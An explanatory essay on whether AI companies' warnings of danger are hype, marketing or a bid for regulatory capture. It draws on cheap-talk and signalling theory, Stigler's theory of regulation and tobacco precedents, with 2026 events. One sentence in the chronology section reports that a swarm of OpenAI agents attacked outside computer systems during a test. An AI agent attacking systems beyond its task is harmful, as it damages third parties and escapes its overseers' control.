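# Are warnings about AI danger hype or regulatory cover? The incentives of companies, media and governments

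## What are AI companies accused of when their warnings are called hype or cover?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on his industry to slow its development of more capable AI. The heads of several rival companies publicly agreed. Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, were both preparing to sell shares on the stock market at the time. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain.

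Since 2023, critics have variously accused AI companies of using warnings about AI danger to sell products, keep out competitors, draw attention from harms that AI already causes, or delay binding law. People often group these accusations under "hype" or "regulatory capture", but each implies different behaviour, and two of them contradict each other.

### The companies and some terms

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Elon Musk runs SpaceXAI. All four build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, also builds large models, and in 2023 it was a leading defender of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Much of the press calls these models "open source." Nvidia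 sells the chips that most of the industry depends on.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as bias, fraud, surveillance and military misuse. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest.

### Four accusations

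The *marketing claim* is the accusation that companies stress danger because it makes their products look powerful to customers and investors. Critics made it in May 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, as did leaders from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and Anthropic. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said in The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) that such talk "makes the product seem more powerful". On her account, the audience infers that a system capable of ending civilisation must also be capable of doing a company's routine work, and is therefore worth investing in.

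By 2026 critics could also point to the timing of the warnings. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) recounts that within one fortnight in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies* (2026), he criticised an Anthropic report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing about this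 while less cautious carmakers existed.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media in September 2026, saw both legitimate concern and financial self-interest. He added that a slower pace suits companies struggling to finance and build their data centres, a motive most critics miss.

The *capture claim* is the accusation that companies stress danger to obtain rules that burden competitors more than themselves. It rests mostly on the cost of compliance. A company with lawyers and a security team can get through an audit or a licensing process that would put a startup out of business. A developer who has published a model's weights also cannot withdraw them if a regulator objects. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made the accusation in the autumn of 2023. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him as saying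 that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", and so they create fear of extinction. In a post that Futurism quoted, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, is the best-known advocate of the regulatory capture claim on the American right. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly responsible for a wave of state regulation that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei rejected the charge, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with him (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump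 administration*). People can make the capture claim without doubting the danger. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supports tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities but objects to restrictions that would leave the leading laboratories in control of frontier AI (The Indian Express, 2026, *The AI safety debate*).

The *distraction claim* is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from harms AI already causes. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told The Atlantic that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" hijacks the discussion of what regulation should solve. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, complained in the same article that such talk distracts from problems people could start working on immediately. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the claim in September 2026 and pointed out that militaries already use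 AI systems to kill people.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested in Undark in 2023 why a company might benefit from such a swap. Reducing bias, surveillance or energy use takes staff and money now, while he suspected that mitigating a hypothetical extinction would take some vague white papers, a series of workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

The *deferral claim* is the accusation that companies call for oversight in general to avoid or soften binding rules. Critics usually cite Altman's conduct in May 2023. He told a Senate panel that government intervention would be critical, and days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if the EU's AI rules proved too strict. After a backlash, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. He had also proposed a new federal agency, which Raji thought would take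 decades to become effective.

In 2026 this accusation also came from people who themselves fear extinction from AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety advocacy organisation, said in the Los Angeles Times report that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will". Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests some frontier models, noted that the companies were offering to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from that body. Stosz now works for a private evaluator, which might well win business from that arrangement.

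An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. This is a fair reply to the claim that the warnings began with the share offering. It doesn't rebut the claim of regulatory capture, because a company seeking rules that favor it would also have called for regulation.

### Where the accusations conflict

| Claim | Whom the warning must persuade | Rules the company should want |
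|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Customers and investors | None that would keep the product off the market |
| Capture | Lawmakers | Strict and costly ones, hardest on small rivals and open-weight models |
| Distraction | The press, the public, regulators | Rules on future catastrophe in place of rules on present harms |
| Deferral | Lawmakers | Voluntary tests, new forums and further study, with nothing binding soon |

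Critics often make several of these accusations at once, and some are compatible. Warnings could both impress investors and crowd out news about copyright. Capture and deferral are harder to combine, because the strict law a company would need to keep out competitors is the kind of law it would be trying to delay. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways that talk of existential risk serves technology companies, and includes both creating burdensome red tape that locks out competitors and appearing to want regulation while avoiding it.

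There are ways to reconcile the two. One company might want strict rules for hypothetical superintelligence and none for the products it sells today, which is how Bristow and colleagues phrase the second item. Or different companies might want different things. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology leaders who all called for regulation and lobbied for rules that suited each of them. The split was still visible in July 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared three proposals:

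- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with power to block a model's release from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, starting with voluntary reviews that could harden into mandatory ones.
- Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, on the pattern of the UN's nuclear agency.

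Critics who fear regulatory capture would naturally object to Amodei's plan. Those who fear that regulation will be put off would object to Hassabis's plan, because it starts with voluntary measures. Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown.

The conflict between these accusations matters most when critics make both against one company. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #191* (2026) described it as similar to, but weaker than, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill to regulate frontier developers. That is evidence for deferral and some evidence against capture. If a critic counts a strict proposal as proof of capture and a weak one as proof of deferral, nothing Anthropic proposes could disprove the accusation.

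### Chronology

- **2019:** OpenAI withholds the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, citing possible misuse.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people sign.
- **May 2023:** Altman testifies to the Senate. The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement.
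- **October 2023:** Ng and LeCun accuse large AI companies of using fear against open-source rivals.
- **October 2025:** Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Sacks says that the company is good at product releases and at scaring people.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic announce preliminary filings for share offerings. Newport publishes his attack on "doom trolling" in the *New York Times*.
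- **September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigns in public over the danger. Amodei publishes his essay, Altman and Musk back him, and Trump dismisses the risk as a "hoax".
- **November 2026:** Anthropic (2026) prices 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raises a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), while OpenAI postpones its own until 2027. At the end of the month Amodei proposes principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).
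- **December 2026:** Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), reports that Amodei opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws on AI.

The companies began giving these warnings years before the share filings, so the filings cannot be why they started. The filings might explain why the warnings grew louder in 2026, but Amodei attributes this to other events that summer. He says AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test. The timing alone is not enough to show which explanation is right.

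### Sincerity, benefit and truth

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three questions as one. Is the speaker sincere? Does the speaker benefit? Is the warning true?

In his essay on the 2023 extinction statement, Calo wrote that he knew many of the signatories, counted some as mentors and friends, and thought most of them were genuinely worried. He also thought that a public fixation on extinction would benefit industry insiders. He judged the risk itself to be low because he saw no obvious path from the machine-learning models of the day to a system with hostile intent. Bremmer agrees with him about the benefit and finds the leaders' rhetoric exaggerated, but he thinks the underlying risks are real.

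A warning may benefit someone other than the person who gives it. LeCun told Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow AI pioneer who warns of extinction, that he and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. LeCun was criticizing the effects of their warnings without accusing Hinton of dishonesty.

Newport's argument, by contrast, is almost entirely about sincerity. If company leaders believe their warnings, he writes, the only moral course is to stop building and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few stockholders. This dilemma leaves out Amodei's stated position that abstaining would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that careful builders can reduce the risk. That belief is convenient for the head of an AI company, and the Ford comparison mocks a version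 of it, but he could still hold it in good faith. Judging the executives' morals also wouldn't show whether the danger exists. Newport's case on that question relies on his separate assertion, as a computer scientist, that companies can build very useful AI products without moving towards catastrophe.

The best evidence of sincerity is what people said before they had anything to sell. Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) collects such statements. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk described AI as humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he asked governments to regulate it. Alexander concludes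 that the stories of corporate plots are "clearly false", but his evidence supports a narrower claim, that these men are very unlikely to have invented the belief to sell shares. It cannot show whether they now time and phrase their warnings to their advantage.

A speaker's motive cannot settle whether a claim is true. Amodei sells frontier models and holds that the danger is serious. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, sold chips to the companies that build such models and rejected predictions of an AI apocalypse. If a financial interest were enough to make a statement false, the danger would have to be both serious and not serious. A financial interest does weaken the speaker's word as evidence, because someone who would gain by making a claim might make it whether or not it was true. A listener then needs evidence that does not depend on the speaker.

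Ng, who has made both the marketing claim and the capture claim, comes close to conceding this. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), he listed five incentives for spreading fear of AI but said any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He wrote that when he argues about a policy, he would rather discuss its effects, such as whether it would stifle open source.

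## When should a warning from an interested party be believed?

A warning can be informative even when the speaker gains by giving it. How informative it is depends on how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning if there had been no danger. That likelihood depends on what the speaker would gain or lose by giving a false warning.

### How far a warning should move a belief

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's product is seriously dangerous. The company gains something from alarm, so it warns about 80% of its dangerous products and 60% of its safe ones. Of 1,000 such products, 300 are dangerous, and the company warns about 240 of them. The other 700 are safe, and it warns about 420 of those. So 240 of the 660 products it warns about are dangerous, and a warning should raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 30%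 to about 36%.

Now suppose false warnings hurt the company, so it gives them for only 10% of its safe products. It still issues warnings for 240 dangerous products, but for only 70 safe ones. A product with a warning now has about a 77% chance of being dangerous.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds of danger by the ratio of how often the company warns about dangerous products to how often it warns about safe ones. The odds start at 3 to 7, a 30% chance. A ratio of 80 to 60 moves them to 4 to 7, and a ratio of 80 to 10 moves them to 24 to 7. If the company warned equally often in both cases, the listener should stay at 30%. A warning should push the belief below 30% only if the company warns more often about safe products than about dangerous ones, and a profit motive alone is no evidence that it does.

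The same method works for a firm that profits from denying danger. Suppose it denies the danger of 95% of its safe products and 80% of its dangerous ones. A denial then lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of danger only slightly, from 30% to about 27%. An admission would raise it to about 63%, because the firm admits danger four times as often when the danger is real. If courts punished false denials so heavily that the firm denied the danger of only 10% of its dangerous products, a denial would lower the estimate from 30% to about 4%.

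Whether to believe a company's warning depends heavily on whether the company gains or loses by giving it. An AI company may do both, since a warning that impresses investors could also frighten customers or help someone suing the company. People who call such warnings hype assume that the gains are larger than the losses.

### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a job applicant, Sally, to explain when such statements deserve belief. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can take her word. If the harder job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

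Most real cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who wants the listener to believe something somewhat higher than the truth. It shows that such a speaker can credibly say only which broad range the truth lies in. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the listener can learn.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), gives a version of the model simple enough to work out by hand. The model can be applied to danger, measured from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely at the start. The company knows the true level and wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 higher. The public knows about this bias. An exact figure would be worthless because the company would always add to it, but the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. A listener who hears "below" assumes the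 middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above" assumes 0.65.

A company whose product is at 0.2 would like the public to believe 0.3. If it tells the truth, the public will believe 0.15, and if it exaggerates, they will believe 0.65. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3, the company tells the truth. If its bias were 0.25 or more, instead of 0.1, no such dividing line would exist and the public would learn nothing from what the company said.

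If this carries over to AI, a company's statement that its technology could be very dangerous might deserve some credit even where its precise estimate of the probability of catastrophe would not. But the model assumes that listeners know the size of the bias, and critics and defenders of AI companies disagree about how large it is. The bias also has some limit, because a real catastrophe would hurt the company and its staff too.

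Game theory always allows for listeners to ignore cheap talk altogether. If they do, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, so listeners are right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin think this is an absurd description of how people behave when the speaker has no reason to lie. People start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less often than game theory suggests.

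### When an act says more than a statement

If words are weak evidence, a listener can look at what the speaker gives up. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) provides the standard model. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit for an employer and others produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. The less productive workers have to spend twice as much effort and money as the others to get the same education.

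Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. The education raises pay by 1, so only the more productive worker gains by getting it. The employer can then tell the two apart, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

In Spence's model, an expensive act is credible only if it costs less for people who have the quality it is supposed to reveal. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

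When a company postpones a product and cites safety, the delay is evidence that it believes the product is dangerous. The company loses the same sales whether or not it believes this, but if it does, it also expects to avoid an accident, so it has more reason to delay. However, a company with no such fears would also delay if it lacked the computing power to serve customers anyway, or if it expected the publicity to bring in more than the lost sales. AI companies have delayed or restricted several models, and how much that shows about their beliefs depends on what they gave up.

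Concern for reputation can also discourage false statements. Spence left reputation out of his model because job applicants appear in the market only rarely, but he noted that someone who expects to return has a reason to report accurately now. AI companies speak to the same governments and customers year after year. Reputation discourages false warnings only where someone can find out which ones were false. Outsiders can check a developer's claim that its model finds software flaws, but a prediction of human extinction is much harder to check because nobody would be alive to confirm it.

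In another branch of the theory, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify whatever they disclose. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this branch to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. Test results that outsiders can reproduce come close to this case, so the main question about them is what the company left out.

### Why a company might want regulation

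Companies usually complain about regulation, so the capture claim also needs a theory of why they would want it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Governments can coerce people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power against its competitors. Stigler thought industries would generally prefer controls that keep new firms out to a cash subsidy, because new firms would enter the industry to share the cash.

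One of his examples was the federal board that regulated American airlines, which had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Another came from the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary says that his most famous line is overstated. Stigler himself recognised limits, noting that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily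 input, and the largest got 3.8%. If that pattern held for AI, a large company that invited regulation could easily end up with rules that favoured its small rivals.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a rule that raises every firm's costs can still increase the market leader's profit. They imagined one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The rule raises the competitors' costs, so they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or lose money first, as it would in a price war. But if customers could switch freely to something the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign AI model, the dominant firm couldn't raise its price and would gain nothing.

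Much of the cost of an audit or a licence is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with sales. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early theory mostly concerned costs that grow with sales. Fixed costs work against small firms in a simpler way, by making it unprofitable for them to enter or stay in the market. A rule that costs each company $10 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% from one with $50 million, which could easily put it out of business.

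An exemption for small firms reverses this, giving them a slight advantage. If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays its 0.1%. The burden is heaviest for a company just over the threshold, for which $10 million is 2% of revenue. A large company that wanted to hold back competitors should therefore oppose the exemption or ask for a much lower threshold. Some AI laws do contain size thresholds, but these don't remove every worry about capture. For example, a rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model would burden open-weight developers of any size.

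A rule worth having can also protect large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman softened Stigler's thesis along these lines. Drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many small banks to close.

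### Sincere campaigners and profiteers

Bruce Yandle, an economist then running the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account of how sincere and self-interested people end up supporting the same law. American towns used to ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because the bans closed their competitors for the day. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many regulations have similar coalitions behind them.

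The text of a rule is more useful to examine than its supporters' motives, because sincere people can support a captured rule and profiteers can support a good one. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that Baptists may care most about the principle, while bootleggers care about the details. Bootleggers would never have supported a ban on *drinking* on Sundays.

He listed some signs that profiteers have influenced a regulation: exemptions for existing products, stricter standards for newcomers, and requirements to use a particular technology. His favourite example was a 1977 American clean-air law that required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal. Both environmental groups and producers of dirty coal celebrated it.

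One person can also play both parts, and Yandle's clues apply just as well to that person's proposals.

### Two precedents from tobacco

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, fought the US Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate cigarettes all the way to the Supreme Court, but in February 2000 it came out in favour of regulation by the same agency. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009), a law student's comment on an earlier version of the bill that became law, quotes a competitor's lobbyist calling the company's positions "nuts."

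Barker argued that they made good sense. The company had spent years negotiating the details. Its chief lobbyist told colleagues he had promised to do everything possible to kill any bill containing a provision the company opposed on state damages claims. The company also criticised two early bills in public while privately gathering support for them, to avoid seeming to dictate terms. One opponent, the tobacco researcher Alan Blum, said the bill could be renamed the "Marlboro Protection Act."

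Congress passed the law in June 2009. According to Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, it gave the agency real powers, including the power to reduce nicotine, and required graphic warning labels. It also exempted products on the market by February 2007 from the approval required of new ones. It banned many flavourings but not menthol, and it prevented the agency from banning cigarettes. Glantz and colleagues, who criticised the compromise, thought even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, the market leader, because it would tend to preserve the status quo. Leading anti-smoking groups had backed the law anyway. The coalition looks a lot like Yandle's, and its bootlegger, Philip Morris, was telling the truth about the need for regulation, because cigarettes kill people regardless of who gains from the rules.

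Through the 1980s, tobacco companies routinely denied that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of Philip Morris documents, quotes an internal industry memo that called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have," because companies couldn't defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Since the companies had this reason to deny addiction whether or not it was real, their denials were nearly worthless as evidence. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law, and in 2009 an appeals court agreed that they had known their statements were false.

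AI differs from both cases in ways that cut in different directions:

- Researchers outside the tobacco industry had established that smoking kills, so nobody needed Philip Morris's word for it. Extinction from AI hasn't happened, and company statements therefore carry more weight in the argument than they should.
- Philip Morris changed course after decades of denial, under pressure from lawsuits and public opinion. Several founders of AI companies described the danger before they had products to sell, which makes their warnings harder to explain as a legal defence.
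- Nobody buys a cigarette because it is deadly. The abilities that make an AI model dangerous, such as skill at hacking, can also make it valuable, so the marketing claim is plausible for AI in a way that it never was for tobacco.
- An exemption for existing products is worth a lot to a company that will sell the same cigarette for decades. It is worth much less to one that replaces its best model every few months. A licence that few others could obtain would be worth more.

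### What each accusation predicts

Evidence separates an accusation from its rivals only if a sincere company would be less likely to produce it. A general call for regulation fails that test. These are more useful things to look for:

- If the marketing claim is right, companies should warn most loudly around product launches and share sales, and mostly about abilities that buyers want. Customers and investors should respond by paying more. Outside testers should find the models weaker than advertised, and companies should rarely give up revenue over the dangers they describe. Expensive delays, or warnings about faults that would put buyers off, would count against it.
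- If the capture claim is right, large companies should ask for licences and other high fixed costs, limits on open-weight models, and special treatment for existing developers. They should fight exemptions for small firms. Where such rules become law, small rivals should close or lose ground. Support for rules that bind only the largest developers would count against the claim.
- If the distraction claim is right, news coverage, research money and lawmaking on present harms should shrink as talk of extinction grows. People who read about extinction in an experiment should become less concerned about bias or fraud. This could happen even if every speaker were sincere. If companies were doing it on purpose, they should also change the subject to extinction when rules on present harms are close to passing. Concern about both kinds of harm rising together would count against the claim.
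- If the deferral claim is right, companies should praise oversight in speeches and oppose specific bills in private, with more opposition as a bill gets closer to a vote. Their own proposals should rely on voluntary tests, distant deadlines or a weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones. Sustained lobbying for a binding law with penalties that would apply to the company soon would count against it.

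## Do AI companies profit from calling their products dangerous?

Anthropic issued several of its 2026 warnings around the time it was raising money. On 12 February it closed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. On 28 May it announced another at $965 billion, and on 1 June it confirmed that it had filed to sell shares. It then published the report on self-improving AI that Newport attacked. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's blog post, sets these dates side by side but doesn't claim that one event caused another. A later post on the same blog, *Same Song, New Ticker*, adds that Anthropic released one model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more ten days before its shares began trading.

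The timing of Anthropic's warnings is consistent with marketing and with almost any other explanation. In at least seven of the first eleven months of 2026, the company raised money, filed for its share sale or launched a major model, so a warning on a random day would probably have fallen near one of these events. A more useful test is whether investors, customers or recruits gave the company more because of its warnings, and whether the company gave up anything in return.

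### Why alarm might pay

Press coverage is the most obvious benefit. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the writer Karl Bode called the reports on Anthropic's June warning "a lot of free marketing." He thinks the company wants people to believe that its software is far more capable than it is, and that the company is developing it ethically.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data company PitchBook, described a benefit that lasts longer than news coverage. He told the Associated Press that the big AI companies are presenting themselves as the safest bet, which appeals to investors and to companies such as Nvidia and Google that provide computing power through deals with AI companies. This makes it harder for smaller competitors to grow. "They're creating a wall or a moat," he said. Unlike the barrier in the regulatory capture claim, this one needs no new law. But Rolfes was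 judging the companies' motives, and he didn't show that investors had turned down smaller companies for being less cautious. And Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried about AI danger, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Warnings can themselves also make a product more attractive. In a 1996 study, the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes. This effect might explain a curious person's first visit to a chatbot, but it is a poor explanation for a large corporate contract, because a business can try out a model on its own work before paying for it. Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2025, according to Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* (2025).

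The evidence on recruitment is better because it comes from Amodei. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. He added that customers sometimes respond similarly. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, but he accepts that the effect is real.

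These recruits were attracted by caution rather than danger, but a reputation for caution is worth little unless people believe the danger is real. The most plausible version of the marketing claim is that Anthropic benefits from being known as the careful company in a dangerous industry, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger whether or not the danger is real.

### One day's trading

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model for safety reasons. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The rise added around $190 billion to its market value.

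Critics could hardly have asked for a better illustration, but there were several other reasons for the shares to rise that day:

- MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.
- *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and reports that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption.
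- The shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, as EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) noted.
- Other technology shares rose too. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등*, a Korean market report, lists gains of 7.4% for Google's parent company and 11.9% for the internet security company Cloudflare. It suggests that investors may have welcomed the safety measures, but also that some were buying Anthropic because it had recently fallen below its offering price.

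Part of the delay was already public, because Anthropic had disclosed in its October share prospectus that it was putting off a training run for more than a month. So the day's trading makes it unlikely that investors regarded the delay as a disaster, but it can't show that they rewarded it.

### Companies that play the danger down

In December 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, found that among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time. If talk of extinction were a reliable way to make money from AI, the companies making the most money from it should have joined in.

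Most of the others had dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI becoming as capable as humans, although his chief technology officer signed that year's extinction statement. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a New Yorker writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion.

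This shows that a company can make a fortune from AI without frightening anyone, but fear could still help a company that needs attention. Nvidia prospered because AI developers bought its chips, whatever they believed about extinction, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon already had enormous businesses. A new laboratory with no product or revenue needs a striking story more than these companies did.

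The people who dismiss the danger have interests too:

- Huang's company sold more chips if its customers kept training larger models. In a phone call with Trump in September 2026, which he took on stage at a conference, he agreed that there had been too much alarm about AI.
- Zuckerberg had regulators to worry about. *The Obsolete Newsletter* cites the journalist Cade Metz's account of a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.
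- LeCun attended that meeting as a Facebook researcher, and his present company would have to comply with any strict rules on AI developers.
- Venture investors such as Sacks make money when young companies grow quickly. Compliance costs and opposition to data centres both threaten that growth.

They may still be sincere. LeCun has technical reasons for his view, and Zuckerberg's remark about hysteria came years before Meta had a chatbot to sell. But their interests are a reason to trust their statements less, and the same is true of Amodei. Huang probably had less to gain from admitting a danger than Amodei did, since Nvidia had no reputation for caution to protect.

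### What the leaders said before they had companies

Amodei, Musk and Altman all described the danger before they had AI companies to promote. After attending an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, Musk agreed to give the field $10 million, according to Astral Codex Ten. Amodei joined OpenAI as an employee and worked mainly on safety. In a 2017 interview he worried about how to make competing developers cooperate, and in 2026 he was still asking for roughly that kind of cooperation.

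Altman's record is less straightforward. In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely" bring about the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." By November 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. In a September 2024 blog post, he didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback he specified was disruption to the job market.

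*The Obsolete Newsletter* argues that this is the opposite of what the marketing claim predicts. As the companies grew, they acquired investors, lawyers and regulators, and frightening talk became a liability. Amodei also became more cheerful in public. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Anthropic was raising a lot of money that year. A critic could correctly reply that optimism sells too, but that would not explain why he chose alarm in 2026.

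A reader of the newsletter objected that Altman might have stressed the risk of extinction while OpenAI needed funding and support, then played it down once safety got in the way of profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to develop AI safely, and that mission helped it attract backers and researchers. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this could have happened, and said OpenAI had gained the most from talk of extinction. But he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

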